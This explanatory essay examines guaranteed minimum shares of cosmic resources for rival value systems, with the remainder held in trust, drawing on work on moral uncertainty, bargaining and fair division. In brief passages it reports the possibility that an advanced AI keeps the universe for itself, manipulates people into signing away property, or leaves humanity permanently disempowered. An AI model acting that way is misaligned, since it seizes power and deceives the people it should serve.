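# Guaranteed minimum shares for value systems, with the remaining resources held in trust

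## What is a guaranteed floor with a residual held in trust?

A guaranteed floor with a residual held in trust is a way of dividing the resources of the long-term future among rival views about what matters. These resources are most of the matter and energy that people or their descendants could ever reach. Each view on an agreed list gets a minimum share at the start, called its floor. The rest, called the residual, goes to a holder who may not use it for their own ends and must later pass it on under a stated rule.

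No published work seems to set out the whole design. Its parts come from writing on moral uncertainty, bargaining, fair division and the governance of space. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) argue for a "guaranteed floor" for weakly supported values, which they call epsilon-magnanimity. The property rights theory of moral uncertainty offers a way to turn degrees of belief into shares. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term future, gives reasons to expect rival views to persist. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay on the same group's site, explains how a first allocation of space might become permanent. The space supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a long scenario written as a policy recommendation, raises the possibility of releasing resources in stages. *Contra AI 2040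 on permanent inequality*, a critical reply on the forum LessWrong, suggests leaving most resources unallocated at first.

### How much there is to divide

Bostrom and colleagues put the number of reachable stars between $10^{18}$ and $10^{20}$, citing a 2013 calculation by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. The calculation assumes that self-replicating probes travel at a meaningful fraction of the speed of light and that no other civilisation blocks them. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that, with suitable engineering, that many stars could support roughly $10^{35}$ human lives.

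A newer estimate, from Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), is larger because it uses the farthest distance that physics allows us to reach. The expansion of space is accelerating, so light leaving Earth today will never arrive at a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies are within that limit, containing between $10^{21}$ and $10^{23}$ stars. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses a round figure of $10^{22}$ star systems. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places the same limit at a redshift of about 1.8 (redshift measures how far expansion has stretched a galaxy's light), which matches Ord's figure. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field photograph are already beyond this limit.

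Travel speed could explain the gap between the two estimates. The radius a spacecraft can reach is proportional to its speed, and volume grows with the cube of the radius, so ships limited to 10% of light speed would reach only a thousandth of the volume that light can. A thousandth of Ord's range is $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ stars, which matches the older range exactly. The match is probably a coincidence, since Bostrom and colleagues name no particular speed. All these figures depend on the standard cosmological model, and Ord warns that the limits might not hold if dark energy behaves differently than the model assumes.

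The scheme divides resources by fractions, which don't depend on the total number of galaxies. The total still determines how much a small share contains. On Ord's count of 20 billion reachable galaxies, 1% is 200 million. A holder could keep the residual for a very long time and still hand over nearly all of it, because the expansion of the universe carries only about three galaxies a year out of reach. Ord calculates that a delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of what is reachable now, and a delay of 100 million years about 2%.

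### Why several value systems might have to share it

A value system is a view about what matters that is definite enough to settle how resources should be used. It can be a moral theory, a religious tradition or one person's considered values. Because a value system cannot own resources, a share "for" one is a share that somebody must use for that system's ends.

More than one such view may remain by the time anybody settles distant galaxies, even though people today agree on a good deal. Forethought argues that they agree largely on things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as health, wealth and freedom. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that only satisfied preferences matter can both back a new hospital. But if each had the technology to build the ideal life, the first may build something close to undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences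 left in it, which the second would count as a poor result. Small moral differences can lead to very different outcomes when people are able to pursue their ideals much further. Superintelligent advisers would clear up factual errors and slips in reasoning, but people who start from different moral premises could still reach different conclusions without making any mistake.

This is contested. Forethought reports that a surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay expected convergence, and thought that even a global dictator would, under good conditions, work out what is valuable and pursue it. If they are right, floors for the losing views would eventually waste a modest amount of resources. Forethought itself thinks that if only a narrow range of futures is very good, we are most likely to reach one through partial agreement followed by trade or compromise.

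Another reason is more physical. *Beyond Existential Risk* raises the possibility that groups with different values will take different territories, roughly in proportion to their power at the time of settlement. Star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack because they are so far apart, in which case the first allocation could last indefinitely. Some sharing would then happen with or without a scheme, on terms that depended on each group's power.

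Any agreed division assumes that whoever holds power later will honour it. The blog post *On owning galaxies* doubts this for a world with advanced AI. It suggests that an AI might keep the universe for itself, or respect property rights in name while getting people to sign their property away.

### Credence, headcount and the appetite for scale

Credence and headcount are two measures of support for a value system. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. Somebody who thinks it 35% likely to be correct, for example, has a credence of 0.35 in it. A headcount is the number of people, or other beings with standing, who hold a value system. The two measures can differ widely, since a philosopher may find total utilitarianism quite plausible while knowing that hardly anyone holds it.

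Value systems also differ in how many resources they can use. A scope-sensitive system is one on which more resources always make the outcome better. In the linear case, such as total utilitarianism, twice the resources bring twice the value, so a second galaxy full of happy lives counts for as much as the first. A satiable system is almost fully satisfied by a small quantity. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "Common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy people at any one time, free and at peace, with Earth restored as a natural paradise. This would need only a tiny fraction of 20 billion galaxies, but by ordinary moral intuition it already has a large part of the value of the best possible future. Hardly anyone would give up a guarantee of it for a 0.1% chance of something better, however good, and a 99.9% chance of extinction.

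Value systems about the same subject can be of either kind. A religion is satiable if its followers want only their holy places and the freedom to practise, and scope-sensitive if they want as many temples as the available matter can make. One person can also have both kinds of preference, such as a desire for comfort that is quickly satisfied and a moral aim that never is.

### The scheme step by step

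1. **Recognise the systems.** Some body draws up the list of value systems that will receive a floor. It needs a test for when two views are distinct, because every extra entry on the list brings an extra floor.
2. **Assign the floors.** Each recognised system gets a fixed fraction of the total, and the fractions add up to less than 1. Floors take effect immediately, so people can begin using them for the system's purposes.
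3. **Hold the residual.** A trustee keeps the rest. It may protect the resources but not spend them on projects of its own.
4. **Fix the weights.** A weight is the fraction by which a system's claim on the residual is measured, and all the weights sum to 1. They might follow credence, headcount or something else. The founders can choose the basis at the start and leave the actual numbers until later, when people have had time to argue and reflect.
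5. **Divide.** The trustee hands out the residual under one of two rules.

The two rules differ in what happens to the floor at the end. Write $f_i$ for the floor of system $i$, $F$ for the sum of all the floors and $w_i$ for the weight of system $i$. The residual is then $1 - F$. Under the additive rule a system keeps its floor and also gets its full weighted share of the residual:

$$\text{final share}_i = f_i + (1 - F)\,w_i$$

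Under the advance rule the floor counts towards the final share, much as a publisher's advance counts against an author's royalties. Each system ends with its weight or its floor, whichever is larger, and the results are then rescaled so that they sum to 1:

$$\text{final share}_i = \frac{\max(f_i,\,w_i)}{\sum_j \max(f_j,\,w_j)}$$

### An invented case with four systems

Suppose there are four recognised value systems, each with a floor of 5% of all resources. The floors take 20% in total, leaving a residual of 80%. Credences serve as the weights unless another basis is named. The table gives the final shares under both rules, and again with headcounts as weights for comparison.

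| Value system | Credence | Headcount | Additive, by credence | Advance, by credence | Additive, by headcount | Advance, by headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense human flourishing | 40% | 70% | 37% | 40% | 61% | 67.3% |
| Total utilitarianism | 35% | 1% | 33% | 35% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Preservation of untouched nature | 15% | 9% | 17% | 15% | 12.2% | 8.7% |
| A tradition of worship | 10% | 20% | 13% | 10% | 21% | 19.2% |

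The additive rule gives the tradition of worship 5% plus a tenth of 80%, or 13% in total. This is more than its credence of 10%, and the difference comes out of the shares of the two largest systems. In general, a system gets more under the additive rule than under a plain division by weight when its weight is smaller than its portion of the floors. With four equal floors of 5%, the break-even weight is 25%, and the rule in effect divides one fifth of the resources equally and four fifths by weight.

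When credences are the weights, the advance rule gives the same final shares as having no floors, because every credence is above 5%. The floors then change only the timing, with each system getting 5% early and the balance later. They affect the final shares only when a weight falls below a floor, as total utilitarianism's headcount weight of 1% does.

That case also shows a small defect in the advance rule. The larger-of figures are 70%, 5%, 9% and 20%, which sum to 104%. Rescaling them cuts total utilitarianism to 4.8%, slightly less than the 5% it was promised and may already have used. At worst, if one system held all the weight, each of the other floors would shrink to about 4.3%. A drafter who wanted a strict guarantee would exempt the floors and rescale only the shares above them.

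### Dividing now, deferring, or doing some of each

The two main alternatives are to divide everything now and to defer everything. Dividing everything now by today's credences gives untouched nature 15%, and if territory is as hard to retake as *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests, that share stays fixed whatever anyone learns later. If people instead hold the residual in trust, and over centuries of argument the credence in untouched nature rises to 35% while the credence in total utilitarianism falls to 15%, nature ends with 33% under the additive rule. If its credence had fallen to zero, nature would still have its guaranteed 5%.

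Deferring everything keeps that flexibility. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of an explicit temporary ban on settling or acquiring resources in space. But pure deferral guarantees nobody a share. If the eventual division goes badly, or never happens because somebody seizes everything, a minority view has no share already secured. People alive now may also want some of the benefit within their own lifetimes, which Bostrom and colleagues treat as a legitimate consideration. Floors address both worries, but they fix a fifth of the total before anyone has the benefit of later reflection.

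### One uncertain agent or many settled parties

The same arithmetic can serve two different purposes. In the first, a single agent, such as a government or a very rich person, controls the resources and does not know which value system is correct. The credences are the agent's own, and the floors hedge against the chance that they are badly wrong. No one else has to agree to the arrangement. Holding back the residual makes sense here because the agent expects to learn.

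In the second, many parties with fixed values must share a universe. None of them is hedging, since the worshippers are sure of their tradition and the utilitarians of their theory. They need terms that each can accept. The size of each side and what it can offer the others may change over time, but no party expects to learn that it was mistaken.

In a footnote, Bostrom and colleagues draw a related contrast between two reasons weakly supported values could get their small share. Many actors with different values might each have some influence, or one extremely powerful actor might choose to be generous. That actor might be generous even with no doubts about its own values.

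The numbers depend heavily on the purpose. For an agent hedging by credence, total utilitarianism ends with 33% under the additive rule, and its floor is a minor part of that. Among parties sharing by headcount, it ends with 5.8%, nearly all of it floor. Weights are also harder to choose among parties, because they have no common credence. A monk and a utilitarian will each report a number close to 1 for their own view, and a third person's credences give neither a reason to accept less.

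## Why guarantee every value system a minimum?

The case for a guaranteed minimum rests mostly on diminishing returns, which Bostrom and colleagues explain with foreign aid. A poor state that gives away 0.1% of its output does so little good that it might as well give nothing. But suppose a state became so rich that 0.1% would buy everybody in the world an excellent life. Giving 0.1% instead of nothing would then matter enormously, while raising the amount to 10% might matter rather little.

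### Epsilon-magnanimity

Epsilon-magnanimity means having at least a tiny amount of generosity. The name comes from the Greek letter epsilon, which mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small quantity above zero. Bostrom and colleagues argue that when resources are extremely plentiful, reducing the chance that there is no altruism matters more than raising the expected amount. They imagine a planner who cares a great deal about what consumers want and a little about animals. While the country is poor, the planner permits factory farming because it keeps meat cheap. As the country grows richer, the savings matter less, and the planner eventually bans it. A planner who cared more about animals would ban it sooner, but one who didn't care about them would never do so.

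A satiable value system gains very little from resources beyond what is enough for it, so almost everything depends on the probability that it gets enough. A guaranteed minimum pushes that probability towards 1, even if the people in power don't care about the value system.

Bostrom and colleagues give three reasons to want such a future. Many people alive today would prefer it, especially those whose modest aims currently lose out because resources are scarce. It is also wise under moral uncertainty, since powerful actors who think some satiable value might be correct can honour it with a tiny share of resources. Finally, people who want to be generous, or who at least feel bound not to be complete jerks, have reason to bring it about.

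Some of these reasons will persuade more actors than others. An actor who needs nobody's consent can ignore what other people prefer, and the appeal to generosity depends on the actor's character. The appeal to uncertainty is probably the strongest, because it relies on the actor's own wish to do the right thing, but it won't persuade a zealot who is certain. None of the three reasons determines how large the minimum should be.

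The proposal covers only satiable values that have a little support and compete with stronger ones only for resources. A wish to keep an old forest standing qualifies if others object only to losing the timber, but a wish to punish heretics does not, because the heretics would object even if punishing them used no resources. Total utilitarianism is also excluded, because a tiny fraction of the universe would not satisfy it. A scheme that guarantees a minimum to every recognised value system, including scope-sensitive ones, therefore goes further than Bostrom and colleagues do and needs some justification beyond theirs.

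The justification might come from their argument about risk. Developing superintelligent AI would expose everyone to danger, including a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of it, so fairness requires that she get part of the benefit if things go well. This argument doesn't depend on wants being satiable. But it supports giving shares to people, so a value system with no living adherents would get nothing.

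### What small floors cost

If a thousand value systems were each guaranteed one millionth of all resources, the guarantees would take up 0.1% of the total. By Ord's count, each system would get 20,000 galaxies. A utilitarian who would otherwise have controlled everything would lose a thousandth of the achievable value, about as much as the expansion of space would remove during a five-million-year delay. This loss rises in proportion to the guaranteed minimum.

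| Floor per system | Total for 1,000 systems | Galaxies per system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 20,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 200,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 2 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 20 million |

Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* recommends aiming to give a small fraction of resources to easily satiable views. This could achieve a near-best future by the standards of many of those views, while using very few resources on a cosmic scale.

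### Insurance for parties who don't know who will win

Floors can also appeal to parties with no moral doubts, provided they don't yet know who will hold power. Bostrom and colleagues adapt the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. Nobody is sure who will build superintelligent AI, or where or when. Most people get less and less from each extra unit of wealth or power, so agreeing to share some of the winnings before the winner is known would improve their prospects. Most would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling nobody's, although the expected number of lives is one in both cases.

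A little algebra shows who gains from such insurance. Suppose that each of $n$ parties receives a floor $f$ and that one party will end up with everything else. A party whose chance of being the winner is $p$ can then expect a share of

$$f + p(1 - nf) = p + f(1 - np)$$

Without floors, a party with probability $p$ of winning all the resources has an expected share of $p$. If there are $n$ parties, one with linear values gains from floors when $p$ is below $1/n$, loses when $p$ is above $1/n$, and breaks even at $1/n$. With ten evenly matched parties, the linear ones are therefore indifferent. A satiable party that needs only a millionth of the total does far better, because a floor of that size raises its chance of getting enough from 10% to 100%.

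The hardest party to persuade is a favourite with linear values. If one of the ten has a 50% chance of winning, floors of a millionth would cut its expected share by four millionths, which it might concede for the sake of goodwill. Floors of 5% would cut its expected share from 50% to 30%, and it would probably refuse. All parties will accept insurance on that scale only while nobody looks like a favourite, and it becomes clearer who is likely to win as particular companies and countries pull ahead.

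The winner also has to honour the guarantee. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* describes how agreements could break down between galaxies. In its example, Earl has spent two million years running hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, as his side of a bargain with Andy. If Andy cheats, Earl can stop, but Andy has already had most of the benefit, and the news may take even longer to reach Andy's other trading partners. The essay proposes superintelligent surveillance aboard every probe. A reader's reply to *On owning galaxies* is more hopeful about property rights, arguing that they could survive because AI may keep following its developers' specifications much as it does today. This uncertainty favours handing over the minimum shares at the outset, since a party that already holds its share has less need to trust the winner.

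### Lowering the stakes of conflict

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that the prospect of enormous growth gives people less reason to fight over shares. When the total is fixed, one side's gain is the other's loss. If the total grows by half, both sides can gain, but each still has a strong incentive to grab 90%. If it grows a thousandfold, the difference between ending with 50% and 90% looks small to the parties today, and securing some large share matters much more than enlarging it.

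The argument depends heavily on the words "from where the parties now stand." Under logarithmic utility, where every doubling of resources is worth the same, moving from 50% to 90% adds the same amount of utility however large the total is. Drexler concedes this in a note, but replies that people care far more about doubling their present income than about doubling a vast windfall, and that the parties face a single decision about a transformative change.

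The risk of conflict supports the same conclusion without that claim about psychology. Suppose each side starts with half of the present total. A side can accept a certain half of the enlarged total, or fight for 90% of it and keep only its original holding if it loses. The table shows how confident of victory a side must be for fighting to have the higher expected utility.

| Growth in the total | Logarithmic values | Linear values |
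|---|---|---|
| By half | 41% | 29% |
| A thousandfold | 92% | 56% |

Growth makes both kinds of party more cautious, but a linear party would still attack if it thought itself moderately likely to win.

A floor of one millionth is far smaller than the large share each side gets in Drexler's bargain, but it improves the position of whoever would otherwise get nothing. A satiable party that can reach 95% of its possible value from its floor has at most 5% left to gain by fighting. But if an aggressor could lose a war and keep its minimum, the guarantee would make attacking less risky, so a drafter would need to make floors conditional on keeping the peace.

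The parties must also believe in the guarantee. *Liberalism Forever* (2026), a paper on whether the case for markets and democracy extends into the far future, lists as one argument for democracy that democratic institutions act as commitment devices and so make revolution less likely. One of the paper's questions is whether this would remain true in the far future, and the same question applies to guaranteed minimums.

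Some motives for conflict would survive any amount of growth. Drexler acknowledges that a desire for power over others remains a problem, and leaves mostly open how unequal parties could feel secure. According to *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, the AI Futures Project's own space supplement warns that people who expect a division by bargaining power will jockey for position during rapid AI progress when they should be cooperating to reduce risk. Floors totaling 0.1% would still leave 99.9% to compete for. Larger floors would reduce this problem more because they would leave less to compete for.

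Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that gains from trade grow as more people share power, because people become more likely to switch from funding their own idiosyncratic projects to funding things nearly everyone values. A party with no resources can't take part in such a deal. But giving a thousand parties a millionth of the resources each would barely change the distribution of power, so the argument mainly supports sharing the remaining resources widely.

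### The case for backing a single theory

An agent who controls the resources and wants to act well under moral uncertainty may have a principled reason to refuse every value system a guaranteed minimum. The most popular rule for such an agent is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend as the default in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). An option's choiceworthiness according to a theory is the strength of the reasons the theory gives for choosing it. For each option, the agent multiplies the choiceworthiness under each theory by their credence in that theory and adds up the results, then picks the option with the highest total.

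This can easily mean giving everything to one cause. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe Jane, who is giving away a fortune. She has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming children is five times as choiceworthy as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% credence in a theory that reverses the ratio. If she gives $d$ per cent to deworming and the rest to soup kitchens, the expected choiceworthiness is

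$$0.6(100 + 4d) + 0.4(500 - 4d) = 260 + 0.8d$$

Every percentage point she moves to deworming adds 0.8, so under the rule she should give deworming everything, for a total of 340. Reserving 1% for soup kitchens would lower the total to 339.2, a loss of about a quarter of 1%. Reserving 20% would lower it by nearly 5%. With linear values on both sides, a floor only lowers the total, and a higher floor lowers it more.

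Kaczmarek and colleagues count this result against the rule. They think an agent should look for the best compromise between theories, whereas maximizing expected choiceworthiness selects the best gamble. Their own proposal gives an imaginary representative of each theory resources in proportion to credence and lets the representatives trade. That would protect a minority theory, but only in proportion to its credence, so it doesn't support a larger guaranteed minimum.

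The rule can also make an agent follow a theory that it almost certainly rejects. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, give the example of a firefighting robot with 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in a strict theory of duty. It can go left, where four people may or may not be trapped, or right, where it can see one person in danger. Going left scores −1 under utilitarianism and −10,000 under the theory of duty, while going right scores −2 and −1,000. The expected totals are −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so the robot goes right, even though it is 99% confident in the theory that favours left. Szabo and colleagues prove that no rule is more vulnerable to this problem. In the Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant suggests that the rule seems to push people towards a fanatical concern for the long-term future,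 while bargaining between theories would justify spreading resources across several worldviews.

Someone can defend guaranteed minimums and still accept expected choiceworthiness, because that rule often recommends a minimum when values are satiable. In a similar case from MacAskill and colleagues, Susan is evenly split on whether a chimpanzee's welfare matters. Two of her options are each fine on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while a third is slightly wrong on both. MacAskill and colleagues think she should choose the third.

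Suppose similarly that an agent has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in a satiable view that reaches 95% of its possible value with a millionth of the resources. If each theory's scale runs from 0 to 1, granting that millionth as a floor lowers utilitarianism's score by 0.000001 and raises the other view's by 0.95. The rule would count against the floor only if utilitarianism's scale were at least about 950,000 times as large as the other view's. Some utilitarians will think it is, given the number of stars at stake, and philosophers disagree about whether such comparisons between theories make sense. The reply also fails for large floors. Raising this one from a millionth to 5% would lower utilitarianism's score by almost another 0.05 and raise the other view's by at most 0.05, so the rule gives little or no reason to do it even if the scales are equal.

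A simpler rule, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, is to act on whichever theory is most probable. With the invented credences of 40%, 35%, 15% and 10%, common-sense human flourishing would receive all the resources, although the agent thinks it 60% likely to be wrong. The rule also ignores stakes. It would deny a satiable view its millionth of the resources to give the most probable theory an equally tiny gain.

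It also depends on how the agent counts theories, which MacAskill and colleagues think is a fatal problem. If the agent notices that common-sense flourishing comes in two slightly different versions and divides the 40% evenly between them, total utilitarianism becomes the favourite and gets everything. The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman propose counting two theories as one only if the agent is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this would divide theories very finely. Someone with 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of a rival would have to follow utilitarianism, even where all 98 agree that it is wrong. That objection holds whatever the size of the floors, although floors have their own counting problem if a view can be split into several versions that each receive one.

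The choice between these approaches is still disputed. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) set out the objections to both rules and develop a bargaining alternative, but tentatively conclude that at least one version of expected choiceworthiness is better than bargaining. Neither rule helps settled parties, because they have no common credences to put into it.

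### Abhorrent and absurd systems

A guaranteed minimum for every value system would also cover those whose followers want to torture people or keep slaves. Restricting it to values that others oppose only because of the resources they use could exclude such systems, but that restriction is hard to apply. Bostrom and colleagues describe the values that qualify once as having "no direct opposition" and once as facing "little objection" apart from their use of resources. Under the stricter wording, hardly any system would qualify. An anti-natalist, who thinks it wrong to create new people, objects to every happy colony, however few resources it uses. Under the looser wording, somebody must decide how much objection is too much, and a majority could use that power against harmless minorities. Forethought notes a similar danger in majority rule, which could ban things that most people don't value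 but a minority values highly.

A drafter could instead admit nearly every system and prohibit certain uses of the resources. The AI Futures Project takes roughly this approach to torture and slavery in its space plan, and concedes that advanced AI might have to think hard to find the precise boundaries. One difficulty is deciding what counts as a negative experience in minds very unlike ours.

Even a millionth of the resources would give an abhorrent value system 20,000 galaxies. The abundance that makes such a tiny share generous to a harmless system would make it catastrophic if given to an abhorrent one. The scheme therefore needs an effective way to exclude abhorrent systems from the start, even with the smallest guaranteed minimums under consideration.

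Absurd value systems are easier to tolerate when the guaranteed minimum is small. If somebody's considered values call for painting planets green, giving up a millionth of the universe to leave them alone is a small sacrifice. But a million such systems would use up everything. Epsilon-magnanimity keeps the list finite by requiring "a little support" for each system. With floors of 5%, there is room for only nineteen systems before the residual disappears, and an absurd system takes as large a share as a serious one.

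### Fixing today's list of values

Guaranteed minimums might also entrench the values that have supporters when the list is made. People have done very little moral reflection so far, as Forethought points out, and longer reflection may lead some of them to views that nobody now holds. A list made today would omit those views and keep giving resources to some that everyone had abandoned.

The objection is easy to answer if the floors total 0.1%, because 99.9% of the resources remains open to later views and the founders can set aside another 0.1% for new entrants. That answer fails if the floors total 20%, as in the invented case with four systems. The founders could let a system's floor lapse when its support disappears, but then the floor would no longer protect systems that lose support.

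Very small floors face the opposite objection. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a future in which AIs that care at least slightly about human welfare keep people alive and comfortable on a tiny part of the available resources, but people permanently lose any larger role. That outcome could satisfy epsilon-magnanimity. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects even to a share of one galaxy each when others hold a thousand, because lifespan may grow almost in proportion to resources.

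The same critique warns that owners can sell a minimum share. After the Soviet collapse, Russians received vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the wealth. The critique proposes forbidding such sales, including indirect ones through loans or very long leases. For value systems, the ban would also stop the people who manage a share on a system's behalf from selling it and keeping the proceeds.

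## Should floors follow credence, headcount or equality?

Once the founders decide how much to set aside for floors, they must divide it among the recognised systems. Suppose the four invented systems share a pool of 20% of all resources. The table shows each system's floor if the founders divide the pool equally, by credence or by headcount.

| Value system | Equality | Credence | Headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
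| Common-sense human flourishing | 5% | 8% | 14% |
| Total utilitarianism | 5% | 7% | 0.2% |
| Preservation of untouched nature | 5% | 3% | 1.8% |
| A tradition of worship | 5% | 2% | 4% |

The choice matters most for total utilitarianism. By Ord's count, its floor is 1.4 billion galaxies if floors follow credence and 40 million if they follow headcount.

The choice of basis for the floors matters less if the residual is divided on the same basis. Under the additive rule, if both followed credence, the tradition of worship would get 10% of the pool and 10% of the residual, so it would end with 10% of everything, as if there were no floors. It would still get part of its share early, and that part would be safe if its credence later collapsed. Equal floors would raise its final share to 13%, and headcount floors to 12%. Founders who want the floors to correct the final division, not just bring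 part of it forward, therefore need different bases for the floors and the residual.

### Splitting a fortune by credence

The most developed argument for credence comes from work on how one person should act under moral uncertainty. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, the philosopher Lloyd describes J, a banker who plans to give away most of her earnings. She has 60% credence in a theory on which global health charities are by far the best use of the money, and 40% in one on which protecting future generations from climate change is far better. The two theories agree about everything else in her life. Lloyd finds it plausible that J should split her donations 60/40, and points out that none of the established rules for moral uncertainty reliably tells her to.

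This answer follows from the property rights theory, which models the problem as a small economy. J imagines one agent for each theory, who is certain that the theory is true. Each agent starts with a share of J's money equal to J's credence in her theory, and can spend it in any way open to J or make contracts with the other agent. Once the agents have finished bargaining, J should carry out their combined decisions. Here they have nothing to trade, so one gives 60% of the money to health and the other gives 40% to the climate.

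In other cases the agents do trade. Suppose J has 100 units to spend on three goods, X, Y and Z, and is evenly split between two theories. On the first theory, a unit of X is worth 10, a unit of Y is worth 9 and a unit of Z is worth −10. The second theory swaps the values of X and Z. If each agent buys its favourite, J ends up with 50 units of X and 50 of Z, which have a total value of zero on either theory. If both agree to buy Y, the result is worth 900 on each. The credences determine what each agent starts with, but bargaining can lead to a very different final allocation.

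Lloyd justifies giving each theory an owner by analogy with a society that has too few resources to satisfy everybody's wants. Such a society can give each person a fair share and let people trade. A morally uncertain person also has too few resources to do everything that might be right, and Lloyd measures each theory's fair share by its credence.

A floor that follows credence gives each system the first part of that share. But the property rights theory provides no reason to stop at 20%, or to give any system a share larger than its credence. Lloyd also wants shares to change when credences change, which suits the residual better than a permanent floor.

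### The defence of proportional division

Kaczmarek and colleagues state the general principle that someone with x% credence in a theory should use x% of their resources as that theory recommends. They note that large sums are already divided in roughly this way. Open Philanthropy, which handled giving for the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, divided money among several "worldviews", each a position on disputed moral and factual questions. This shows that the idea appeals to practical people, but it is weak evidence that the idea is right.

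A better argument is that proportional division doesn't require a common scale for different theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues call their version the moral marketplace. With two theories, the agents' representatives choose the option $a$ that maximises

$$\big(CW_1(a) - CW_1(d)\big)\times\big(CW_2(a) - CW_2(d)\big)$$

Here $CW_1$ and $CW_2$ are the two theories' choiceworthiness scores, and $d$ is the outcome if the representatives fail to agree and each spends its own share. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by ten makes the product ten times as large for every option, so the same option still has the largest product.

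Setting floors by credence prevents a theory from gaining influence just because its scores are large. A theory with 1% credence, like the strict theory of duty that decided the firefighting robot's choice, starts with only 1% of the resources. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) calls this principle "Proportional Say" and applies it when nobody knows how to compare two theories, so that their influence depends only on credence. This is an advantage for floors because total utilitarianism's scores grow with the number of galaxies and could otherwise outweigh every other theory's.

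### A parliament in one person's head

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) uses delegates where Lloyd uses owners. An uncertain person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. In a parliament of 100, the four invented systems would have 40, 35, 15 and 10 delegates. The delegates negotiate before they vote, and can trade votes or propose new options.

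Newberry and Ord favour "proportional chances voting", in which an option with 15% of the votes has a 15% chance of winning. Under plurality voting, a bloc with 51% of the delegates could ignore everyone else. If a lottery decides, even a large bloc has reason to bargain with a small one, because the small one might win the draw.

Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is ordering dinner. Forty of her delegates care only about human welfare and want the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. Thirty care about vertebrates as well and want the linguine with clams. Ten care about all animals and will accept only the lentil curry, and twenty object to pork but to nothing else. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would most likely settle on the curry, which few would rank first but none strongly objects to.

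A parliament with delegates allotted in proportion to credence could choose floors that have very little to do with credence, because delegates for satiable value systems would gladly trade votes for a guaranteed share of the galaxies. With 10 delegates out of 100, the worshippers would have a 10% chance of deciding how to use the whole universe. If a millionth of it would nearly satisfy them, they should give up that chance in return for a guaranteed millionth, and the other delegates should be happy to agree.

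Lloyd regards this kind of result as a defect in bargaining that starts from a lottery. Suppose that in J's case the health theory values giving a fraction $h$ of the money to health at $\sqrt{h}$, while the climate theory values money linearly. Bargaining then gives health about half the money instead of 60%, because health's representative accepts less to avoid the risk of getting nothing. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should reduce its share. That seems right for the health theory, which could have used the extra money, but it is less persuasive for a tradition of worship that gives up two billion galaxies it had no use for.

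Newberry and Ord add a refinement that works only when one person imagines all the delegates. The delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, but the person then follows the option with the most votes. This keeps the incentive to compromise and avoids the risk that an option with very few votes wins the draw. Real parties, unlike imaginary delegates, would find out that no lottery takes place, so they would have to hold one or do without the incentive.

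### Where proportional division breaks down

Proportional division needs something divisible. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a runaway trolley that will kill two strangers unless somebody pushes George, a man with a heavy backpack, into its path. An agent with 10% credence in a theory that requires the push and 90% in one that forbids it can't divide the push between them. One remedy is to hold a lottery with a 10% chance of pushing him, which one of the three philosophers finds plausible and another finds wildly unattractive. The other is to do whatever the lottery would most probably select. Some decisions about space are also indivisible. Giving preservationists 3% of the galaxies doesn't give them 3% of what they want if they want nobody ever to launch a probe.

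Sometimes a split is possible but is the worst choice. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine ten giraffes trapped in one flooding mineshaft and twenty canaries in another, with only enough bricks to block one shaft. Dividing the bricks between the shafts would create debris that kills every animal. One theory gives more weight to the canaries and the other to the giraffes, but the split is the worst option under both. Under both, leaving the shafts alone, which saves some of each species, is also better than tossing a coin to decide which shaft to block.

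Shares can also cancel out. Jane is evenly torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism. If half her savings fund fertility treatment and the other half fund contraception, the effects offset each other. Under each theory, Kaczmarek and colleagues score the favoured cause 10, the opposing cause −10 and malaria nets 3. The split scores zero on both theories, whereas giving everything to malaria nets scores 3 on both. The representatives in their marketplace would agree to fund the nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore defend proportional division as a starting point, and their defence depends on the parties being able to bargain afterwards.

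A harder objection is that floors based on credence ignore stakes. Kaczmarek and colleagues acknowledge that the appeal of a proportional split depends partly on both theories treating the decision as high-stakes. Distant galaxies matter enormously on total utilitarianism and hardly at all on common-sense flourishing, yet common-sense flourishing gets the larger floor if floors follow credence.

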